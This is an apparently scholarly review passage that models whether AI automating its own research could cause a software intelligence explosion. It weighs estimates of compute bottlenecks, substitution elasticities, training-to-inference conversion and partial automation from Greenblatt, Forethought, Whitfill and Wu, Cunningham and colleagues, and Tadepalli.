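Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated the elasticity of compute from researchers' opinions instead of budgets. Using his own guesses and some poll responses, he judged that researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, once they had adapted. This implies an elasticity of 0.4, the base-10 logarithm of 2.5.

He took compute to grow fourfold a year and software efficiency 3.5-fold. He estimated that quality-adjusted staff doubled each year, but counted this as only 1.6-fold growth in labour, because doubling the number of people achieves less than making the same people work twice as fast. Greenblatt's first calculation combined these figures wrongly, as he later acknowledged. The corrected version is:

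g_R = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.84

r = ln 3.5 / 0.84 ≈ 1.5

fixed-chip value = 0.6 × 1.5 ≈ 0.90

If software improved fourfold a year instead, the value would be 0.99. Greenblatt also came to think that each doubling of training efficiency supplies about two doublings of AI labour, which would raise his central value from 0.90 to 1.8. But the 0.90 already assumes that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling every AI researcher's speed. If doubling efficiency only doubled the number of AI researchers, the reduction he applies to human recruits would apply to AI researchers too, and the value would be 0.63.

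The difference in elasticity accounts for a little over half of the gap between 0.90 and 0.32. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates and an elasticity of 0.4, the fixed-chip value is 0.64. The poll and the budget should measure the same elasticity, so the gap between 0.4 and 0.67 means that at least one of them is misleading. Researchers may underestimate how much they rely on compute, or laboratories may be spending more on chips than they would if they could hire freely. The poll answers are at least about a change in the right direction, because they concern a large cut in compute per researcher, and automation would also leave each researcher with far less compute.

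### Cheaper experiments

So far, the calculation assumes that the number of experiments stays fixed if the stock of chips does. Davidson objects to this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that researchers need experiments, and that doubling efficiency lets them run twice as many on models of a given ability. Both inputs, researchers and experiments, would then grow during a software intelligence explosion.

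The strength of this reply depends on how much cheaper useful experiments become. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency yields 2^x times as many useful experiments per chip. On fixed chips, useful experiments then grow at x times the rate of software efficiency, and the fixed-chip value becomes:

0.96 × (0.33 + 0.67x)

The result is 0.32 if x is 0, 0.64 if x is 0.5, and 0.96 if x is 1. On this calculation, if the compute needed for experiments fell by the full amount (x = 1), a fixed supply of chips would no longer reduce progress, which would be close to the threshold.

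However, the formula includes the compute that better software will save on future experiments but omits the same savings between 2022 and 2025, when software was also improving. If x was 1 during those years, useful experiments grew at 1.3 + 1.1, or 2.4 log points per year, research effort grew at 1.89, and r was only 0.58. With the same x before and after automation, the fixed-chip value is 0.32, 0.48 or 0.58 for an x of 0, 0.5 or 1. No constant x can raise the value above 1 if it was below 1 to begin with, because the past growth rate of software already includes any help from experiments needing less compute. Davidson's reply therefore makes an explosion more likely only if software improvements start to save more compute on experiments than they did before.

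It might do so if laboratories used the compute they had saved to keep up with larger models. As the largest training runs grew, researchers may have needed larger experiments to learn anything about them. If the stock of chips were fixed, the largest run would stop growing, and laboratories could hold their best model's ability constant for a while and use less and less compute to experiment on it.

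A sceptic can use the same observation to argue for a low x. If a useful experiment has to use, say, 1% of a laboratory's compute, better software does not increase the number of experiments the laboratory can run. Forethought answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the compute. It also notes that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments fell significantly. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed.

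The second answer also changes the estimate of r. If only near-frontier experiments count, and their number stayed constant, compute added nothing to the past growth of effort. Effort then grew at just 0.33 × 0.85, or 0.28 log points per year, and r was 3.9. Multiplying by the labour share gives a fixed-chip value of 1.3, the same as the labour-only ratio. Each view of what makes an experiment useful leads to a different result, provided the analyst applies it to the past as well as the future:

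| A useful experiment needs | Past growth in useful experiments, log points per year | Fixed-chip value |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of computation | 1.3 | 0.32 |
| Enough computation to reach a fixed level of performance | 2.4 | 0.58 |
| A fixed fraction of the largest training run | 0 | 1.3 |

Ho and Whitfill's correction is consistent only with the view in the first row. It counts the rapid growth of raw compute as past research effort, which contradicts the view that only near-frontier experiments matter.

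There is some evidence that compute matters as a research input. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the algorithms that most improve capabilities at scale also tend to need the most compute to find and validate (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, 2025). Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments support this, since the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was small in small models. A laboratory that tested only small models could have missed much of the Transformer's value.

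However, many improvements are small changes to an existing design or dataset, and testing one takes less compute when the rest of the training process does. These savings may still lag behind the growth of AI labour, because a method that reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers can leave the compute needed for trial training runs unchanged.

### Letting the shares change

A fixed labour share implies that AI labour keeps its full percentage effect however plentiful it becomes. With a million AI researchers queuing for the same chips, that may no longer hold. Economists usually allow for this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

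R = [s E^ρ + (1 − s) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here E and L are measured relative to their starting levels, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute easily enough that effort can grow without limit with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and effort approaches a ceiling set by compute. A σ of 1 gives the fixed elasticities used so far.

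Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion in each case. They hold experiments fixed along with the chips, so x is 0. In terms of r and β, the conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1. The labour share drops out, because labour eventually does almost all the work.
- If σ is 1, r times the labour share must be above 1.
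- If σ is below 1, β must be below 0, so that percentage improvements get easier to find as software gets better.

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI labour. The condition would be easier to meet if experiments needed less compute. If x is between 0 and 1 and σ is below 1, experiments eventually limit research effort, and progress accelerates only if x times r is above 1. If x is 1, both inputs grow together and σ makes no difference.

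The labour share can change a lot before these limits apply. If it starts at one third and AI labour grows a hundredfold while the stock of chips stays fixed, the elasticity of effort with respect to labour rises to 0.89 when σ is 2.58 and falls to 0.07 when σ is 0.7. With r at 0.96, the fixed-chip value rises from 0.32 to 0.85 in the first case and falls to 0.06 in the second.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

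Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a cost-minimising laboratory responds by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. If it hardly changes its mix of inputs, σ is close to zero.

Their data contain 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from the data company PitchBook, and compute prices from the cost of renting the chips that each laboratory probably used. They took wages from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and filled most of the gaps with job adverts and salary websites. Because they had no series for research compute, they added up the training compute of each laboratory's published models and assumed that research compute was always a third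 of that total, a ratio reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

One fit to the data treats raw research compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Labour would then be a good substitute for compute, and scarce chips would not prevent an explosion if r were above 1. The other fit uses the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by training compute, and gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments rises too.

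The estimates differ because, relative to wages, compute became cheaper while the rapid growth of frontier models made near-frontier experiments more expensive. Laboratories shifted strongly towards compute, but they did not replace near-frontier experiments with staff.

Neither result is conclusive. The estimate from the second specification depends heavily on the assumption about research compute. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every laboratory can run the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year. Research compute then changes only in proportion to training compute, and the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

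The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu assume that experiments use a third as much compute as final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%, a ratio of nine to one. The two sources may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not bias σ, but nobody knows whether the error was constant.

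A σ near zero is also hard to reconcile with past software progress. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant and nothing could replace them, research effort could not have grown, and software progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. The estimate can be right only if researchers were the scarcer input until now. In that case, compute would become the bottleneck once AI supplied the researchers.

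The estimate for raw compute is less stable than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the 0.89 estimate as qualitatively similar to the main result, but the main estimate is above 1, and an estimate below 1 means that compute limits progress. Other checks change little. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives 2.30, and using local wage levels to correct for two-way causation gives 2.77.

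Whitfill and Wu note one statistical reason to doubt the raw-compute version. Adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version were correct. Both also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, which calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

### How low a ceiling

Before these estimates existed, the argument relied on studies of other industries. Epoch AI cited a σ of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and concluded that a software-only explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought reconstructs the argument by asking how much faster software could improve with today's compute and unlimited AI labour. It gives both inputs a weight of 0.5. The last column repeats the calculation with Ho and Whitfill's compute share:

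| ρ | σ | Maximum speed-up, compute weight 0.5 | Maximum speed-up, compute weight 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 2.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 14 |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

Economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought. Davidson finds the resulting maximum speed-ups hard to believe, because unlimited AI labour could improve every part of the training process, choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the failures early. He considers a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0. That range is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and it depends on the weights. With a compute weight of 0.67, for example, a ρ of −0.2 gives a maximum below 10.

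He also doubts that the industrial estimates apply, because they usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automation could raise the ratio of labour to compute by many orders of magnitude. This difference is a good reason to distrust both a precise ceiling and the assumption that labour's effect stays constant over the same range.

Over longer periods, economists tend to find higher values of σ, perhaps because firms invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. They might also find a route to better AI that needs few large experiments, such as better scaffolding, and one such route would be enough to avoid the bottleneck. But the new methods would still need testing, and the speed of testing depends on the chips.

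The industrial studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence for the size of the effect, but better researchers probably do save compute in a way that extra researchers don't, because they waste fewer experiments.

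Davidson concludes that limited compute is unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

His view of the early stages depends heavily on experiments needing less compute over time. Even at a ρ of −0.2, the low end of his range, the labour elasticity falls well before research speed reaches its ceiling. With equal weights, it drops from 0.5 to 0.39 after a tenfold rise in AI labour and to 0.20 after a thousandfold rise. If experiments kept needing as much compute, r would have to be above 2.6 after the tenfold rise and above 5 after the thousandfold rise for progress to keep accelerating.

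## From better software to more research labour

The conditions for an explosion have so far mostly assumed that doubling software efficiency, A, doubles the supply of AI research labour. This holds for inference efficiency, but most estimates of r use training efficiency. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that it is unclear how to convert a gain in training efficiency into a number of researchers. They add that nobody knows whether returns to research effort are similar for the two kinds of efficiency.

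They estimate the size of a possible AI workforce by converting tokens into researchers' working days. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that equals one researcher's working day, the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. This number could be ten times higher or lower because the number of tokens per day of work is uncertain. Better software can raise it by reducing the compute needed to generate each token or by getting more research out of each token. Training a model with less compute does not do either by itself.

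### The conversion exponent

Suppose that each doubling of A multiplies the research labour from a fixed stock of chips by 2^m. If m is 1, labour doubles too. If m is 0.5, labour rises by only 41%, and if m is 2, it quadruples. Labour then grows at m times the growth rate of A. Leaving experiment compute aside, the equation for changes in growth becomes:

d ln g_A/dt = (λm − β) g_A

Progress accelerates if r × m is above 1.

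Tadepalli's average growth rates gave an r of 1.07. With an m of 0.5, r × m is 0.54, and if λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 35% longer than the one before. With an m of 1.1, which was Greenblatt's first guess, r × m is 1.18 and each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. Every doubling takes the same time if m is 0.93.

Price data make up half the weight in Tadepalli's average and already measure inference, so only the other half needs converting. That narrows the range to 0.87–1.11, which still includes the threshold.

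A projection by Chan and colleagues also depends on the value of m. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and take 4.5 months as the first doubling time. Progress then becomes ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. This assumes an m of 1, which they call "potentially questionable" for training efficiency. If m were 0.5, λm would be 0.70, less than β, so progress would slow, with each doubling taking 24% longer than the last. The projection also leaves out limits on compute and uses a λ above 1, a value Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic.

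If the number of chips is fixed and experiments keep needing the same amount of compute, the condition also includes labour's share of research effort and becomes (1 − s) × r × m > 1. With Ho and Whitfill's fixed-chip value of 0.32 for (1 − s) × r, m would have to be more than 3.

### What a laboratory can do with a training gain

If new methods let a laboratory reach any given level of performance with a quarter of the training compute, it could train the same model with fewer chips. Running each copy would take as much compute as before, so the laboratory would gain labour only by moving chips from training to running AI researchers. If it had split its chips evenly between the two, the first halving of training compute would let it run 50% more researchers and the second another 17%. Even if training required no compute, the number of researchers would only double.

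The laboratory could instead train a smaller model of equal ability. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with a quarter of the compute makes the model about half as large and trains it on about half as much text. The compute needed to process a token is proportional to the model's size when the input is short, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. The chips could therefore run twice as many copies, so m is 0.5. A rule of thumb in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) implies the same value. Under that rule, the compute for a single use of a model is close to the square root of the compute that trained it.

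This value assumes that software improves the use of parameters and data equally. If the fourfold gain came entirely from more effective parameters, the model could be a quarter of the size, and m would be 1. If it came entirely from data, the model would need less text but just as many parameters, and m would be 0. So m for smaller models could be below 0.5 if most past progress came from better data and better data mainly substitutes for more data.

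A laboratory can get more from the gain by overtraining, which means training a small model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that overtraining can reduce inference compute about fivefold if training compute rises about 16-fold. If training methods become 16 times as efficient, the laboratory can make the model a quarter of the size, which reduces inference compute fourfold. It can then use the saved training compute for overtraining, which reduces inference compute another fivefold. The total reduction is 20-fold, so m is about 1.1.

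But it can do this only once. When the model is as small as overtraining allows, the next 16-fold gain in training efficiency reduces running costs only fourfold, so m returns to 0.5. Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes models two to four times cheaper to run, which implies an m between 0.5 and 1.

Developers have already used some of this one-off gain. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla rule would recommend. How much further they can shrink is uncertain. The paper cites one estimate that models cannot usefully go below about 30% of the recommended size, and another study that trained models on 10,000 tokens per parameter, against about 20 under the Chinchilla rule, without harming the loss.

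The shrinkage is also a reason to doubt that the price data measure software progress accurately. A 42% yearly reduction is 0.54 log points, nearly half of the 1.17 that Gundlach and colleagues found for inference on GPQA Diamond. If developers achieved all of it by using extra training compute, software progress was only 0.63 log points and r falls from 1.36 to 0.73. The true correction is probably smaller, because a model that shrinks without extra training compute also gets slightly worse, so part of the saving comes from a loss of ability.

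Finally, the laboratory could spend as much as before on training and get a better model that costs the same to run. The number of copies would not change, but each would do more or better research.

| Use of a fourfold gain in training efficiency | AI researchers on the same chips | m |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same model for less | Same number, plus a one-off gain from freed chips | Close to 0 in the long run |
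| Train a smaller model of equal ability | 2 to 4 times as many | 0.5 to 1 |
| Train a better model with the same running cost | Same number, each doing the work of perhaps 4 to 16 | Perhaps 1 to 2 |

A laboratory that wanted as much research as possible would choose whichever of the three uses gave the most labour, so m should be close to the highest of the three values, not their average.

### How many copies a better model is worth

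The range of 1 to 2 in the last row comes from measurements of how far extra inference compute can make up for less training. A developer can use the extra compute to have a model reason for longer, search through possible moves, or produce many answers and keep the best. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that for most language tasks, 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could replace a tenfold increase in training compute. A model with ten times the effective training compute would then match 10 to 100 copies of the weaker one, which gives an m between 1 and 2.

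Ruiloba Portilla's newer analysis includes reasoning models. The best models in one band of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. He describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, which is nearer 1.2. If better software reduced token use as much as extra training compute does, without increasing the compute needed per token, m would be between 1.2 and 1.4. With an r of 1.07, r × m would then be 1.2 to 1.5.

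These figures are only a rough guide to research labour. The models with more training compute may also have used newer methods, and answering a science question is a much smaller task than planning a series of experiments.

### Quality against quantity

The number of weak researchers needed to replace a strong one depends on the work. Villalobos and Atkinson found that inference compute could replace the most training compute on tasks where a computer can easily check the answers, such as writing formal mathematical proofs or programs that must pass automatic tests. On these tasks, a million times as much inference compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. Where answers were hard to check, inference could replace only a tenfold increase in training compute, and this took about 28 times as much inference compute.

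Testing an idea in AI research often takes a lot of compute, because it may require a training run. Suppose one in ten of a strong researcher's ideas is good, but only one in a thousand of a weak researcher's. If tests took no compute, a hundred weak researchers could replace the strong one. If every test needs compute, they also need a hundred times as much of it for experiments, and the stock of chips is fixed. If the weak researcher would never have the idea, no number of copies could replace the strong one. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

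In that case research labour is not a single quantity, and m has no fixed value. It could be very high when a better model first solves a problem that no copy of the old one could solve, and low when the remaining work is routine.

The benchmark data provide some evidence that quantity has limits. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period he examines. He also compares two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train but uses only about 40% more parameters per token. It scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much with each extra token, although the smaller model gained more per token on some easier tests. Two models are a small sample, but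 the results suggest that quality matters most on hard tasks.

A smaller model that supposedly matches a larger one may not be able to replace it in research. Ruiloba Portilla cites research that found a critical size below which a model cannot learn rare, complex tasks, however much data it has. Two models may therefore predict ordinary text equally well even though only the larger one can do unusual research.

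Counting copies alone can therefore greatly understate the gain in labour. Forethought cites Greenblatt's guess that a million times as much effective training compute would give a laboratory 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The increases in number and speed multiply to 4,000, which alone gives an m of 0.6. For m to reach 1, the improvement in capability would have to be worth another factor of 250. Forethought puts that improvement at about three times the gap between a typical expert at an AI company and a top expert. The main uncertainty is whether this is worth a factor of 250, and no study has measured it directly.

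### How Forethought reaches 1.2

In their 2025 model for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden try to include quality in the estimate of r. They count any improvement as a doubling of software if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of parallel copies would. Their r also applies to a fixed stock of chips, so it is comparable with (1 − s) × r × m, not with the ratio of past growth rates.

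They start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times:

| Step | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | – | 1.4 | Growth in training efficiency and in the number of researchers |
| Better training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments (1.7) and studies of human productivity (2.5) |
| Developers improve models after initial training | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
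| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| Hardware stops reaching new scales | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two estimates of progress on ImageNet |
| Returns worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Assumed distance to the limits of software |

The first adjustment has the most influence on the result. If it were 1.7, the value from the machine-learning experiments, r would end at about 1.0, and if it were 2.5, at about 1.5. Without any allowance for more capable models, r would be about 0.6. (These figures keep the other multipliers and have the last step remove 30%, as it does in the original.)

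The multiplier of 1.45 for improvements after initial training is a judgement, because the size of individual improvements does not show how fast they accumulate.

Forethought may have reduced r too little to account for limited experiment compute. Its model gives compute half the weight in research effort. If useful experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, holding the number of experiments constant would halve r instead of reducing it by a quarter, and the final figure would be 0.8. Forethought chose the smaller reduction partly because the number of near-frontier experiments has not risen.

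Davidson and Houlden suggest that researchers found easy software improvements each time more compute became available, and that this could not continue if the stock of chips were fixed. They estimate the size of this effect by comparing Epoch AI's 9-month doubling time for ImageNet efficiency with OpenAI's 16 months, because they think OpenAI's method removes the effect. But OpenAI's figure is within the uncertainty of Epoch's estimate, so the difference between the two may not be real.

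In the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by about ten orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero as it does, dropping by 0.17 per order of magnitude. They expect about three of those ten orders of magnitude to be achieved by 2030.

Only the starting value of 1.4 is a measured ratio. The adjustments are judgements that first nearly triple it and then reduce the result by 70%. These large corrections nearly cancel, which is why the final value of 1.2 is close to 1.4. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 is also a judgement. Davidson and Houlden allowed a factor of three in each direction and spread the probability evenly on a log scale. About 58% of that distribution is above 1, which is the basis for their "probably (~60%)" for initial acceleration.

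Forethought's model combines r with guesses about how much full automation would speed up progress when it arrives, how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when research is done in parallel. It gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and does not put much faith in the specific numbers.

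As a check, Forethought estimates r from reductions in the compute needed to run a trained model alone. It lowers the vision figure from 1.4 to about 1 to convert training efficiency into inference efficiency. It then raises the result to between 1 and 2, because developers have other ways to reduce this compute, such as storing the model's parameters with fewer digits or sending easy tasks to smaller models. Forethought concludes that r is still fairly likely to be above 1 without any gain in capability.

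However, this check leaves out the three downward adjustments in the main estimate, all of which would still apply with a fixed stock of chips. Together they multiply r by about 0.3, which would lower the range from 1–2 to 0.3–0.6. With Forethought's own adjustments, r is above 1 only if more capable AI researchers are worth considerably more than extra copies.

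## When AI does only part of the research

The threshold for r assumes that AI does all the research in a laboratory, which is not yet the case. While people still do part of the work, doubling AI labour less than doubles research effort, so the feedback is weaker than under full automation. Three economic models from 2026 relax the assumption of full automation or add feedback from outside software research.

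### The response of research effort to capability

Cunningham and colleagues trace a feedback loop in which better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and that effort produces better software. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Let q be the number of ECI points that models gain when training efficiency rises by one log point. Let p be the rise in research effort, in log points, from one more ECI point. If the number of people and chips stays fixed, research effort grows at p × q times the growth rate of software efficiency, and the equation for changes in growth becomes:

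d ln g_A/dt = (λpq − β) g_A

Progress therefore accelerates by itself if

r × p × q > 1

The product pq replaces the conversion exponent m, but it measures the response of all research effort, including work that AI cannot do. If AI helps with only a small part of research, p is small, so the same formula covers any degree of automation.

With threefold yearly growth in both software efficiency and research effort, r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. Cunningham and colleagues base q on the relationship between training compute and ECI scores across models. One log point of compute adds about 6.5 ECI points, so a tenfold increase adds about 15. They assume that a gain in software efficiency raises capability as much as an equal gain in training compute.

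With these values, p must be above 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The arbitrary scale of the ECI does not matter here. If Epoch AI doubled every gap between scores, q would double and p would halve, so their product would stay the same.

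To estimate p, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Studies of the older generation did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, so the calculation takes the starting gain as zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, in a survey published in the system card (the safety and testing report) for Claude Mythos Preview. This gives:

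p = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

r × p × q = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

The feedback is about 9% per point, a little over half the 15% needed. To reach 15% over the same 16 points, the engineers would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive.

### How much AI helps researchers

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite a METR survey of technical workers from May 2026, whose respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table treats each report as the total gain over 16 ECI points, with r at 1:

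| Productivity gain | Gain per ECI point, log points | r × p × q |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold, low end of METR's survey | 0.021 | 0.14 |
| 2-fold, high end of METR's survey | 0.043 | 0.28 |
| 4-fold, Anthropic's engineers | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| 11.7-fold, needed to reach the threshold | 0.154 | 1.00 |

Output data also show a large increase. Anthropic has reported that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Spread over 16 points, an eightfold gain would be 13% per point, still below the threshold. More lines of code need not mean proportionally more research, since AI may write longer programs or engineers may use it for work they would otherwise have skipped.

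The survey measures the productivity of engineers, but research also needs compute for experiments. If labour contributes a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, making all labour four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of only 4^0.33, or about 1.6. That reduces the gain per ECI point to 2.9% and r × p × q to 0.19. The gain would be smaller still if Claude helped engineers write code but helped little in choosing what to test.

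Another problem is that the 16 points measure the distance to Opus 4.8, while the survey appeared with Mythos Preview. If the engineers were using a model that scored higher than Opus 4.8, it took a gain of more than 16 points to make them four times as productive.

The current value of p could be higher than 9%, mainly because that figure is an average since February 2025, and AI may have helped very little at first and much more later. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, p would now be ln 4 / 8, or 0.17, which is above the threshold. But if labour is a third of research effort, even a p of 0.17 would give less than 6% per point. Tom Cunningham and colleagues think the value is probably rising, and say their calculation does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration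 "very loose" and consider the effect of capability on research to be its most uncertain link.

The estimate of r matters as much as the survey does. With a fourfold gain, an r of about 1.8 would bring the product to 1. If better software raises capability less than an equal gain in compute would, q is below 6.5 and the threshold for p is higher. This could happen if the stock of chips is fixed, because some past inventions, such as the Transformer, gave their full benefit only in larger training runs.

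### The share of research that AI performs

Research spending provides another way to estimate p. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory minimises its costs, p equals the share of its research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the increase in copies that is worth as much as one more ECI point. They use Villalobos and Atkinson's work on trading training compute for inference compute to put that increase at 0.15 to 0.3 log points, or about 16–35% more copies of the model.

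Multiplying 0.15 to 0.3 by a q of 6.5 gives an m of about 1 to 2, the same range that this trade-off gave under full automation. With r at 1, acceleration requires m times the spending share to be above 1. Laboratories must therefore spend more than half their research budget on running AI researchers if m is 2, and no share below 100% is enough if m is 1.

No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1%. It could now be anywhere from a very small part to nearly all of that compute. The range for m may also be out of date, because it combines studies of different tasks and model generations.

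Direct comparisons show that AI can already do some research tasks better than people, but not others. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent system cards report that models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Anthropic has also compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025.

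METR measured how progress on one research task changes as a developer spends more on AI labour. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, so the exact limit is uncertain, but it suggests that extra AI labour adds little once the agents have found the improvements they can.

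The same problem could end a period of fast progress across a whole training system. Suppose a system has two components that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that component ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even unlimited improvement to that component could not more than double the system's original efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result using few resources, as in making a model faster to run, and least where checking requires many resources, as in designing a new network.

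### Why more copies are not enough

Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, because some number of first-year computer science students would then be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model divides research into tasks and lets AI progress in two ways:

- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
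- Efficiency is the amount of research that AI produces per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do.

These definitions differ from the usual ones. Under them, an AI that starts to write better code at the same cost has become more efficient, because it could already do the task. Quantity and quality are still interchangeable within a single task.

The tasks are complements, so a laboratory cannot replace all its experiment design with more programming. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.61. The calculations below apply his formula to an imaginary laboratory with 100 human researchers. AI labour is measured in researcher equivalents, and the laboratory divides people and AI among the tasks as productively as possible.

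| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour | Total research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | About 420 |
| 50% | 9,000 | About 540 |
| 50% | Unlimited | About 590 |
| 90% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 9,000 | About 6,400 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a tenfold increase in AI labour raises research effort by less than 30%, because the 100 people still have to do the other half. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the parts of a process that do not improve come to limit the whole. Increasing the share of tasks AI can do also brings limited gains without more AI labour. With 900 units of AI labour, raising that share from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the laboratory would only spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

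An explosion in this model therefore requires two ratios to be above 1. If g_I is the growth rate of inference efficiency, the efficiency ratio is

r_E = g_I / g_R

This is the usual r, with inference efficiency in the numerator. The capability ratio is

r_C = g_H / [(1 − σ) g_R]

where g_H is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. The factor 1 − σ makes the condition easier to meet when a laboratory can substitute one task for another. With σ at 0.61, halving the human-only share raises the limit on research effort almost sixfold. With σ at zero, it only doubles the limit.

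As the level of technology rises, the lower of the two ratios determines whether growth accelerates. In Tadepalli's model, people still do some tasks at every level of technology, but growth can accelerate without limit if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks quickly enough.

### From time horizons to tasks

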